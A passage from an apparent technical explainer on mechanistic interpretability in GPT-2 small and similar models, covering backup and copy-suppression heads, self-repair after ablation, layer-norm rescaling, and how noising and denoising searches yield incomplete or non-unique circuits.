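Together the two heads raise the logit of "Mary" and leave the logit of "the" unchanged, because their effects on "the" cancel. Ablating either head halves the increase for "Mary" and changes the logit of "the" by 2. The heads are therefore not copies, and neither could replace the pair even if its output doubled, because its effect on "the" would no longer be cancelled. A researcher who measured only the logit difference between the names would miss the change in "the" and classify the heads as additive halves.

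Some heads in GPT-2 small have several roles, as superposition requires. For example, L10H7 is a negative name mover, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it also has a high induction score. They gave each head a single label for their comparison, but caution that this is a simplification.

Splitting each head's weights separately could miss an operation that exists only in the sum of several heads. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set, might do better. Merullo and colleagues regard their own method as similar in spirit. A sparse autoencoder trained on an attention layer's combined output can learn a direction that several heads write together. Researchers can then measure how much each head contributes to that direction, both on texts where the heads agree and on texts where they don't.

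## Why do other heads compensate when one is removed?

Later components process the changed residual stream as they would any other, with no direct information that a head is missing. They compensate if the change happens to make them raise the right answer's logit more, or lower it less. In GPT-2 and similar models, researchers have found that some heads stop suppressing the answer, other heads start copying it, the final layer norm scales up what remains in the residual stream, and some MLP neurons stop cancelling the missing head's output.

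### Heads that stop suppressing the answer

L10H7 lowers the score of a word that the model is about to repeat. Take "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". *Copy Suppression* describes three steps:

1. Earlier components predict "love", which has already occurred in the text.
2. L10H7's query at "and" reflects this prediction and matches the key of the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
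3. The head's OV matrix writes against "love", which lowers its logit and leaves more probability for "war".

In the Mary-and-John task, the name movers make the prediction, and the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, respond by suppressing "Mary".

Without the name movers, these two heads have little left to suppress. The researchers replaced the signal the heads receive from the name movers with one from sentences about three unrelated names. L10H7's attention to the right name then exceeded its attention to the wrong name by only 0.08, and L11H10's by only 0.0006. A head that attends equally to both names lowers their logits about equally, so it barely reduces the logit difference between "Mary" and the wrong name.

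To find out how much of the compensation this explains, the researchers removed the name movers and measured how far each later component's direct contribution shifted towards the right name. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total shift. This fits reasonably well with the knockout by Gong and colleagues, in which the eight backups accounted for about half.

L10H7 does this with most words, not just names. Its weights show that for 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. The QK matrix is also consistent with this account, since for 95.7% of tokens, a query representing the prediction of a token matches that token's own key better than any other key.

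*Copy Suppression* also gives a figure of 76.9%, which measures something different from the 39%. The researchers stripped L10H7 of everything except copy suppression and ran the model on OpenWebText. At each position, they kept only what the head moved from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly there. From that, they kept only the part that lowered the logits of those same tokens, and they replaced the rest with averages. They then measured how far the model's predictions had moved from normal, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

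$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL with only copy suppression kept}}{\text{KL with the head's whole direct output averaged}} = 76.9\%$$

Keeping only L10H7's copy suppression preserves about three quarters of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions in ordinary web text, as measured by KL divergence. The figure is 82% for the average change in the model's loss (its prediction error), but only 45% for the size of the change on individual predictions. Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% on the KL measure, though none scored as high as L10H7, so the test evidently preserves some behaviour that isn't copy suppression.

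The negative heads can also compensate for each other. When L10H7 suppresses the prediction of a word, it leaves less for L11H10 to suppress. Ablating L10H7 leaves the prediction at full strength, so L11H10 suppresses it more. This compensation accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the model's loss.

### Heads that start copying the answer

While the name movers are copying "Mary", their output makes some later heads, called backup heads, attend less to "Mary". When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more, and because they copy names, the logit for "Mary" rises.

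The evidence comes partly from the weights. *Copy Suppression* tests whether what a name mover writes would attract a later head to the same name or keep it away:

1. Take the vector that represents a name after the first MLP, and pass it through the name mover's OV matrix. This gives what the name mover writes when it copies that name.
2. Pass the result through the later head's QK matrix as a query, and score it against the key of each of 141 names.
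3. For each key, rank all 141 copied names by their scores, and see where the matching name comes.

The matching name usually ranked near 1 for the negative heads, which means they attend most to a name that the name mover has just copied. It usually ranked near 141 for the backup heads, which means they attend least to that name.

The test used no sentences, so a poor choice of prompts can't explain the result. But it showed only which way the name movers would push a head's attention, not how strongly they push it in a given sentence. It also covered only heads in layers 10 and 11, which leaves out L9H0 and L9H7, the two backups the name movers can't influence.

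It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. It doesn't seem to be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary", though that is the obvious candidate. Adding more of this direction to the negative heads' queries makes them attend more to "Mary", but the backups don't consistently attend less, as they should if they responded to it. Removing the direction from the name movers' signal to the backups also hardly changed what most of the backups contributed. The name movers must therefore write something else that suppresses the backups, but the researchers couldn't identify it.

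Even the negative heads depend on more than the predicted name. When the researchers broke down L10H7's preference for "Mary" over "John", slightly more of it came from the rest of the name movers' output than from the direction that raises the logit of "Mary".

### Compensation in ordinary text

The Mary-and-John task is narrow, so compensation there might be unusual. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested individual heads on ordinary text instead, in models including GPT-2 small and medium, several sizes of Pythia (a family of open research models) and Meta's Llama-7B. The tests on Pythia-1B used a million tokens from The Pile, its training data.

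They resample-ablated one head at a time and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. They also measured the change in the head's direct effect. The difference is the repair:

$$\text{repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

The repair is positive if ablating a helpful head worsens the model's prediction by less than the head's direct effect. A single head strongly affects only a small share of tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged the repair over the 2% of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect.

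In all the model families, the model compensated for the removal of many later-layer heads, but this repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. In Pythia-410M, heads L22H11 and L20H6 showed repair on average, but on some tokens there was hardly any, and on others the model regained more than the head had contributed. For L20H14 in the same model, the head's direct effect did not clearly predict the damage from removing it. It would therefore be misleading to say "the model repairs 70% of the loss" about a single head on a single token.

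That 70% comes from *The Hydra Effect*, which ablated whole attention layers instead of single heads. It tested a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. In its examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, later components together restored about 70% of the loss in the answer's logit.

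MLPs often contributed as much to the compensation as other attention heads did. They normally lowered the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less once the attention layer supporting that token was removed. The MLPs' share of the compensation grew with the depth of the ablated layer. At layer 23 of 32, where the compensation was most regular, almost all of it came from MLPs lowering this logit less.

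### The final layer norm

The final layer norm causes some of the repair, even when no head or neuron changes its output. Before the unembedding, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If removing a head shortens the stream, this divisor shrinks, so the remaining contributions become larger.

Suppose the stream has a part of size 8 in the direction of "Mary" and a part of size 6 at right angles to it, so its length is $\sqrt{8^2 + 6^2} = 10$. Suppose also that the logit of "Mary" is 10 times the "Mary" part divided by the length, and that one head supplies 3.5 of the 8.

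| | "Mary" part | Unrelated part | Length used | "Mary" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Head removed, length frozen | 4.5 | 6 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Head removed, length recomputed | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

The head's direct effect is 3.5, but removing it costs only 2.0. The layer norm has restored 1.5, or 43% of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda give the general formula, where $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it:

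$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

In the example, $S/S'$ is 4/3. The first term adds 2.67 to the logit and the second subtracts 4.67, for a total change of −2.0. The existing logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution, so even a small change in the divisor can offset a noticeable part of the drop.

Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, leaving aside constant offsets, so it can widen an existing gap between "Mary" and another name but can't change which name has the higher logit. It also can't explain why the contributions of L11H2 and L10H7 to the right name switch from negative to positive, because multiplying a contribution by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

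Rushing and Nanda could observe rescaling almost in isolation in Pythia-160M. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in each of its layers, so only the layer norm can react to the loss of a last-layer head. On the 2% of tokens where one such head, L11H2, mattered most, ablating it reduced the layer norm's divisor 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. This is probably because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream when the head strongly supports a prediction, so removing that output makes the residual stream vector shorter. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, although the head had been supporting it.

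Across many layers and models, the layer norm restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda calculated the share for each token and capped it between 0 and 100% to limit extreme values. Setting the share to zero for tokens where rescaling made the loss worse pushes the average up, while cutting off values above 100% pushes it down. The figure is also a share of the head's direct effect, not of the repair. If the total repair were 60% of the direct effect, the layer norm would account for half of it.

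Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether rescaling alone could make the backups in GPT-2 small look more important. They removed the name movers while holding the divisor of every layer norm at its value in the intact model, then measured how much more it mattered to ablate a backup once the name movers were gone. With the divisors frozen, the eight documented backups kept 81% of this increase, while the average increase for other heads fell from about zero to slightly below it.

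Rescaling therefore explains roughly a fifth of the backups' growth in this task. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which disturbs the length of the stream more than other methods, so the small share is fairly strong evidence that the backups' response is real. This share doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which is the share of a head's direct effect that rescaling restores across several models on ordinary text.

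### Neurons that stop erasing

Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and the MLP's output is the sum of what they write. Some of these neurons cancel part of an earlier head's output, which researchers call erasure. Removing the head also removes the input that triggers this cancellation, so the logit falls by less than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Removing the target of copy suppression has the same result, but copy suppression happens in attention heads rather than MLPs.

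To find the neurons responsible, they ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M and looked at the last MLP. For each of the 2% of tokens on which this MLP compensated most, they picked the neuron whose contribution increased most. In most cases, that neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The MLP's total output nearly always raised the correct token's logit on these examples, so measuring only the total would have hidden the neurons that lowered it.

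A few neurons can do much of the compensating. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in each of four models, including GPT-2 small. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most responsive neuron restored at least 10% of head L30H8's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

Picking the most responsive of thousands of neurons after measuring their responses makes them look more decisive than they are. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly, some helping and some hurting, and mostly cancel out. The neurons that help also vary with the text. For L10H11, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. GPT-2 small has a recognisable set of backup heads, but there doesn't seem to be a fixed set of backup neurons.

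### Does dropout cause it?

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. This is a natural guess because a model that regularly loses some of its activations during training would benefit from having several components that can supply the same information.

*The Hydra Effect* found compensation in a model trained without dropout or any related technique. The Pythia models were also trained without dropout and also compensate, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. The researchers say that they disproved the dropout hypothesis, but that goes too far for GPT-2, where dropout could still have made compensation stronger.

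One comparison gives weak evidence that dropout contributes to the compensation. *Copy Suppression* also found compensation in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, but it was weaker. However, GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, while Pythia uses separate ones, which could also explain the difference. A better test would be to train two copies of GPT-2 small that differ only in dropout, then remove the name mover heads from each.

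Dropout might even discourage some kinds of compensation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write in seven families of models. In five of them, each layer tended to partly reverse the output of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers of about −0.2 (−1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones). GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence to dropout, because Phi-3 is based on Llama 2 but adds dropout after its attention and MLP blocks, as GPT-2 does, though two families are too few to establish the cause.

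This kind of correction can turn into compensation. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer could instead write in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the model. They caution that such an extreme change may trigger some other repair mechanism. The pattern is also absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain why GPT-2 compensates. L10H7 does oppose earlier heads in GPT-2 small, but that is one head's behaviour, not a general relationship between neighbouring layers.

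### Is it a safeguard or a by-product?

Nobody removes heads from a model in normal use, so backups that existed to protect against missing heads would use parameters on a problem that never arises there. However, *The Hydra Effect* suggests that training updates might occasionally break a component, which would give an advantage to a model that could cope with the damage. The paper calls this "natural dropout" and stresses that it is conjecture.

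Compensation could also be a by-product of how the model normally works, which would not require such damage. A component's ordinary job may depend on what earlier components have written, so removing one of them changes how the later component does its job. Layer norm is the clearest example, since it rescales the stream on every text and the repair follows from simple arithmetic.

Copy suppression also helps during normal operation by lowering the logits of words that the model would otherwise repeat by mistake, which reduces its loss on average. Removing L10H7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from somewhat overconfident to somewhat underconfident.

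It is still unknown why training produces heads like L10H7. *Copy Suppression* offers three possible reasons:

- They limit overconfidence. Once the model is nearly certain, being more certain gains little if it is right and costs a lot if it is wrong.
- They correct crude copying. Earlier heads may learn that words tend to recur, and later heads may learn when they don't.
- They correct a side effect of using one matrix for both embedding and output, which tends to make the model predict the current token again.

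The last reason can't fully explain negative heads, because they also appear in models with separate matrices. Researchers could test the other reasons by checking, at intermediate stages of training, whether negative heads appear along with copying or with overconfidence. None of these reasons requires a missing head, so any of them would make the repair a by-product.

The backup heads are harder to explain. Rushing and Nanda discuss iterative inference, the idea that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer revises it. For example, an early signal might indicate that a name should be copied. The first head able to copy the name does so and also writes a signal that the copying is done. If that head is removed, the early signal stays in place and a later head responds to it. The later head would then be an ordinary name mover that normally doesn't copy the name because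 an earlier head already has.

Some evidence fits this account. On more general text, the backups sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also start copying names in the Mary-and-John task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. And some heads contribute less when they receive their own output as input. For example, Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 medium to the stream that the head reads. The head's direct effect fell, as expected if its output indicates that the task has already been done. Other heads contributed more in response, so this is not a general rule.

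Iterative inference also fits the difference in compensation between name movers and the heads that act before them. Rushing and Nanda report, though only anecdotally, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. They also point out that S-inhibition heads belong to a complex circuit, whose task successive layers can't easily repeat. In GPT-2 small, removing L5H5 or L8H6 hurts performance far more than removing the strongest name mover. Copying a name to the output is simpler, and several later heads can do it as long as the necessary information is still in the residual stream.

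The by-product explanation is well supported for the layer norm and fairly well supported for the negative heads and the erasing neurons, because each does something in the intact model that can account for the repair. It is plausible but less certain for the backup heads, because nobody has identified the signal that keeps them from copying. If that signal also prevents the model from counting the same evidence for "Mary" more than once, it would be useful even when no head is removed.

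## Why do single-head tests give incomplete circuits?

A single-head test disables one head and measures how much worse the model performs with every other head still in place. If another head can compensate, the score is low, and a researcher who builds a circuit from the highest-scoring heads may leave out one or both heads. The circuit can still reproduce the model's predictions almost perfectly, so the usual check on a circuit doesn't reveal that heads are missing.

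### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues judge a circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. All three criteria use $F(C)$, the average logit difference when the output of every head outside the circuit $C$ is replaced by its average. $M$ is the full model, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in the set $K$.

A circuit is faithful if it scores nearly as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

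$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

It is complete if the two also stay close after the same removals. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, this incompleteness score should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

It is minimal if every head $v$ in it makes a difference under some condition. For each $v$, there should be a set $K$ of other circuit heads for which this score is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

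The minimality test allows the researcher to remove $K$ first because a head with a working substitute would otherwise look unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the criteria with a model that contains two identical chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either chain works. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when the model gives the right answer and 0 when both chains fail. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ has a perfectly faithful circuit, because both it and the model score 3. But removing $C_1$ from both lowers the circuit's score to 0, while the model still scores 3 because it has $C_2$. The incompleteness score is therefore 3, the worst possible. The circuit that contains both chains passes this test. It is also minimal, because once $C_2$ is removed, removing any component of $C_1$ lowers the score from 3 to 0.

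Completeness is closely related to cross-interaction. Let $R$ be all the heads outside the circuit, and $D$ the damage from an ablation. Running the circuit alone means ablating $R$, so the faithfulness gap is $D(R)$. If the researcher removes $K$ as well, the gap between model and circuit becomes

$$F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K) = D(K,R) - D(K) = D(R) + X(K,R)$$

A faithfulness test never removes a circuit head, so it measures only $D(R)$. In the example, $D(R)$ is 0 and the cross-interaction $X(K,R)$ is 3.

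### How the indirect-object circuit scores

The 26-head circuit for the Mary-and-John task produces a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovers 87% of the model's performance.

A full test of completeness would have to try every subset of the 26 heads, or about 67 million sets. Wang and colleagues instead tried ten random sets, each class of heads in turn, and sets that they built greedily. The greedy procedure repeatedly draws ten of the remaining heads at random and adds the one with the largest effect to $K$. The random sets and the classes gave small incompleteness scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy sets gave scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (It is a coincidence that this percentage matches the one for faithfulness.)

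The paper lists four of the greedy sets, each with four to seven heads. One is L10H7, L5H5, L2H2 and L4H11. All four combine heads that write names to the output with heads that help detect the repeated name, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain what the sets had in common. Perhaps heads outside the circuit, such as the duplicate-token candidate L0H5, still supply some of the lost information in the full model. Testing ten random sets can easily miss a problem that only particular combinations expose.

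The circuit passes the minimality test, but the threshold is low. Removing any head changes the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some set $K$ of other heads already removed. The effects range from 0.04 for the backups L9H0 and L11H9 to 1.30 for L0H1, a duplicate-token head. L5H8 also needs a favourable choice of $K$, and changes the score by 0.24 after both negative name movers are removed.

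Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups, the negative name movers, and some of the induction and duplicate-token heads. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so a researcher who compared faithfulness alone would choose the naive circuit. It probably does so well because the backups push the output toward "Mary" and the negative name movers push it away from "Mary", so leaving out both groups changes the output very little.

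Removing heads at random or by class shows that the naive circuit is incomplete. For example, without its three name movers, the naive circuit has no head left to copy the answer, but the full model's performance hardly drops when the same heads are removed. Under the greedy search, however, the naive circuit and the 26-head circuit have similarly large incompleteness scores. Adding the backups therefore fixed the failures the researchers knew to look for, but not others.

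Opposing heads can distort faithfulness in other models too. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same three criteria to a deeper model and finds that a set of 189 heads alone outperforms the intact model. Removing the remaining late heads helps because, on balance, they counteract the heads in the set.

### What noising and denoising miss

Researchers now often search for circuits automatically, and many of the methods score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Chen and colleagues use a small model to explain what these searches miss. In it, two heads, A and B, feed one receiver, which adds their values. The ADDER version outputs this sum, the AND version subtracts 1 from it and sets negative results to 0, and the OR version caps it at 1. Each head writes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, except that B writes 1.5 on the clean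 prompt in the ADDER version.

| Gate | Both corrupted | Only A clean | Only B clean | Both clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Noising misses the OR gate because the gate's output stays at 1 when only one head is corrupted. Denoising misses the AND gate because the gate's output stays at 0 when only one head is restored. Both methods find the ADDER gate.

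Most searches use noising, and they make the problem worse by also selecting for small circuits. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains all the edges of every AND and ADDER gate but only one edge of each OR gate. Adding another edge from the same OR gate makes the circuit larger without making it more faithful, so a search that rewards small, faithful circuits favors discarding it.

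There are three common kinds of search method. Greedy search tests edges one by one and drops each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Gradient estimation uses gradients to approximate each edge's effect with all the other edges left in place. Learned masks give each edge a trainable value that determines whether it is kept, and these values are trained so that a small set of edges reproduces the model's output.

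In the small model, gradient estimation with noising finds neither edge of the OR gate, since each looks useless while the other is in place. Greedy search finds one. It drops whichever edge it tries first, then has to keep the other because nothing else supports the output. Learned masks also keep one of the two, and which one depends on the switches' starting values.

### Testing the gates in GPT-2 small

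Chen and colleagues ran one method from each family on GPT-2 small, with both noising and denoising. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. This works only when the noising and denoising circuits have about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is much larger, for instance, some ADDER edges will appear only there and be mislabelled AND.

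To check the labels, they removed either one or two random edges leading into the same receiver in the Mary-and-John task and measured how far the predictions moved. They repeated this 30 times for each receiver. For AND gates, removing two edges moved the predictions about as far as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two moved them much further. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect, but that result follows partly from the definition, because an edge gets the OR label only if noising missed it. The comparisons between one edge and two are better evidence that the gates describe something real.

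The OR gates almost always join heads of the same class. For example, an S-inhibition head receives OR edges from several induction heads, and a backup name mover receives OR edges from several S-inhibition heads. AND gates tend to join heads of different classes, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. The three name movers reach the output through an ADDER gate.

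The OR gates between induction heads and S-inhibition heads seem to conflict with the group ablations in the isolated circuit, where the effects of L5H5 and L6H9 were close to additive. The conflict may arise because an edge test changes the input to only one receiving head, while ablating a head changes the input to all of its receivers. L5H5 feeds all four S-inhibition heads, so a loss that is negligible at each one could still add up. The gate diagrams also come from a single search method, and Chen and colleagues do not count how often the pattern holds.

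### What combining the two directions gains

Chen and colleagues then combined noising and denoising in a single search, which could include an edge based on either method. They tested this search on the Mary-and-John task and two others. In one, the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In the other, it has to continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 edges.

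Unlike Wang and colleagues, they measured completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model and checking how much worse the predictions became. If the circuit contains every route to the answer, the rest of the model should not be able to produce the answer without it. With all three search methods, removing a combined circuit worsened predictions more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for gradient estimation, which finds no OR edges by noising alone.

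The combined search also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of the resulting circuits disagreed. The table shows how many more disagreements there were with noising alone than with the combined search, in the Mary-and-John task:

| Edges in each circuit | Greedy search | Gradient estimation | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|
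| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

This fits the small model. Greedy search and learned masks keep an arbitrary edge from each OR gate, so a new seed can change which edge is kept, whereas gradient estimation doesn't involve such a choice. Chen and colleagues attribute the growth down the columns to larger circuits containing more OR gates. But for learned masks, the excess stays at roughly 8 to 10% of the circuit's size, so it may grow simply because larger circuits have more edges that can differ. The table shows only the difference between the two searches, so a combined search could still vary a good deal from seed to seed.

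The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, except with gradient estimation, where they were clearly more faithful. Circuits from denoising alone were the least faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is therefore mainly theoretical, since it is hard to show that a circuit is better when it is no more faithful than existing ones. They suggest that the gates could help control models. If one task uses an edge that another task needs removed, the edge can be removed without harming the first task if it belongs to an OR gate there, because another edge can replace it.

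### What a noising score contains

Real heads rarely behave like perfect gates, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a more general account of why noising and denoising disagree. It comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's total effect among the routes by which it acts. When a researcher patches one head, the residual stream and the other heads in its layer still carry information around it. The head and this surrounding information can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four possible runs. Write $Y(\text{surroundings}, \text{head})$ for the logit difference in each:

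$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{corrupted})$$

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(\text{clean}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean}, \text{corrupted})$$

The denoising effect is called the pure indirect effect, because only the head itself brings in clean information. The noising effect also depends on how the head's output combines with clean information from elsewhere. The difference between the two is the interaction, so

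$$\text{noising effect} = \text{pure indirect effect} + \text{interaction}$$

For L9H9, the strongest name mover, this gives

$$0.294 = 2.575 - 2.281$$

The interaction is negative because other heads make up for most of L9H9's absence in a clean run. As a result, noising alone shows about a ninth of the effect the head can have.

L8H6, an S-inhibition head, shows the opposite pattern. Its pure indirect effect is −0.02 and its interaction is 1.24, so its noising effect is 1.21, the largest of any head. Its signal about the repeated name doesn't help in the corrupted run, where no name repeats.

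The interaction can be large only if the clean and corrupted runs differ substantially and the later layers respond in a nonlinear way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper bound:

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_{\text{head}}\| \cdot \|\delta_{\text{surroundings}}\| \cdot \text{maximum curvature}$$

The first two factors are how much the head's output and its surroundings change when the prompt changes. The third is the maximum curvature of the logit difference as the residual stream moves between the four runs. If the later layers only added and scaled their inputs, this curvature would be zero, and noising and denoising would always give the same result.

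### How the corrupted prompt changes the rankings

Because of the first two factors, the two methods should agree most when the prompts are nearly the same. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in each model by both methods and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
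|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | The two names change places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Later year | The year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | The year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

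With the same model and task, changing the corrupted prompt lowers the correlation between the rankings from 0.919 to 0.509. Even rankings that agree closely can be incomplete, since noising misses all four induction heads when the names are swapped.

With three unrelated names, noising and denoising find different parts of the circuit. The circuit has 26 heads, so this table counts how many of them each ranking places in its top 26 out of 144:

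| Class | Heads in the circuit | In the top 26 by noising | In the top 26 by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Induction | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Previous-token | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 19 | 14 |

Noising finds all the heads that detect the repetition but misses half of the backups. It also ranks the name mover L9H6 142nd, while denoising ranks it second. Denoising finds the heads that can supply the answer themselves but misses nearly all the heads whose signals work only when there is a repeated name to refer to.

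Combining the two rankings recovers 23 of the 26 heads, which supports using both. The other three, the negative name movers and L11H2, fall near the bottom of both rankings because they lower the logit difference in the intact model. Sorting heads by the absolute size of their effect would move all three up, but L11H2 would then appear only to reduce support for the right answer. A researcher would have to remove the name movers first to learn that L11H2 can also act as a backup. Combining noising and denoising can't solve this problem as long as both methods patch one head at a time.

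### Why ablating every head costs less than ablating the circuit

Interactions between whole groups of heads can be even larger. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with those from sentences about three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did the same to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all 144 heads replaced in 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so a few unusual sentences can't account for the result.

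The total breaks down into the damage from ablating the circuit, the damage from ablating the other 118 heads, and the cross-interaction between the two groups:

$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 \approx 3.68$$

Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been removed. These heads therefore help in the first case and favor the wrong name in the second. Some of them may copy names regardless of which one is repeated, which would favor "John" because it appears twice.

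With all 144 heads replaced, no information about the names in the sentence reaches the last position, so the model should favour neither name on average. A drop of 3.68 therefore brings the logit difference to about zero, while a drop of 4.75 brings it to about −1.1, a preference for "John".

Removing these 26 heads does more damage than removing every head in the model, partly because heads outside the circuit push the wrong way. This complicates the completeness test that Chen and colleagues use, which counts more damage from removing a circuit in the circuit's favour. The formula from Wang and colleagues handles this case better because it counts the outside heads' push towards "John" against the circuit. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the incompleteness score is $|1.44 - 2.52| = 1.08$.

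The figure of 1.44 is also the circuit's faithfulness gap in this experiment, about three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues report. With a gap that large, the circuit would recover only about 60% of the model's performance. One likely reason for the larger gap is the ablation method. Wang and colleagues replaced the missing outputs with averages, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from individual sentences.

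### Is it enough to explain the intact model?

One reply is that a circuit only has to explain how the intact model produces its answer. On this view, a head that contributes only after someone disables another head isn't part of the normal mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit as a collection of components that is sufficient for a behaviour on the chosen prompts, and add that researchers usually don't claim to have found the smallest such collection. They also say that backup behaviour fits poorly with attempts to define a circuit.

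A circuit can reasonably leave out the backup heads L10H2 and L11H9 because they are the closest to dormant in the intact model. That reason doesn't apply to heads that are already active there. L10H10 and L10H1 copy "Mary" in the intact model, and the two negative name movers lower the logit for "Mary" on the same sentences. The naive circuit omits all four and still has a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so a circuit can match the intact model's output and still be a poor description of even that model.

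The defence also makes the circuit valid only for the prompts that the researcher tested. Some backup heads copy names in more general text without ablation, so a head that is inactive in 15 sentence templates may be part of the normal mechanism in other text.

Finally, explaining only the intact model leaves open what happens when heads are removed. Someone who wanted to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences might use the circuit to choose which heads to remove, take out the three name movers, and find that the model still answers correctly. Gong and colleagues point out that researchers find and test circuits by ablation, and that a circuit that explains the intact model can be incomplete under ablation. Some heads became more important after the name movers were removed. When Gong and colleagues added these heads to an incomplete version of the circuit, its incompleteness fell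 from 0.47 to 0.24, which left about half of the gap.

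## Does one behaviour have a single circuit?

Several circuits can pass the same faithfulness test, so passing it doesn't show that a circuit is unique. Suppose heads A, B and C each write 1 towards the right answer, and the readout caps the sum at 2. The intact model outputs 2, and so does any circuit with two of the heads. All three two-head circuits are perfectly faithful, and removing a head from any of them drops its output to 1. Any two of these circuits share one head, but no head belongs to all three. A search for the smallest faithful circuit returns one of them, and which one can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

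Requiring completeness would rule out every circuit in this example except the one with all three heads. If a researcher removes A from both the model and the circuit of A and B, the model still outputs 2 but the circuit outputs 1. The example therefore has three smallest circuits but a single mechanism with one spare head.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 small

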